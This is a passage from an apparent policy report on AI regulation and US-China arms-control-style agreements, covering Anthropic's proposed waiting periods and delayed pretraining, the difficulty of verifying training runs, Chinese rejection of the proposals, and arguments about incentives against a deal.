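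His second essay, on November 30, added a waiting period of 14 days before a new Anthropic model may help improve the next one, and proposed 60 to 90 days for the law. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. This is a small example of Daley's problem, because no satellite image could confirm Anthropic's claim that a training run is not happening, though evaluators inside the company might be able to.

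Support outside Anthropic is thin. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the November proposals. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the September essay, which also called for Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and crack down on smuggling.

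NIPP, a US defense policy think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons does not suit it. This is a strong objection to limits on what AI can do, but a weaker one to a duty to report large training runs, since chips and data centers can be counted even if capabilities cannot.

A harder obstacle is that one or both sides may not want an agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Daley argues that if a small lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would gain little from giving its rival early warning, however good the monitoring was.
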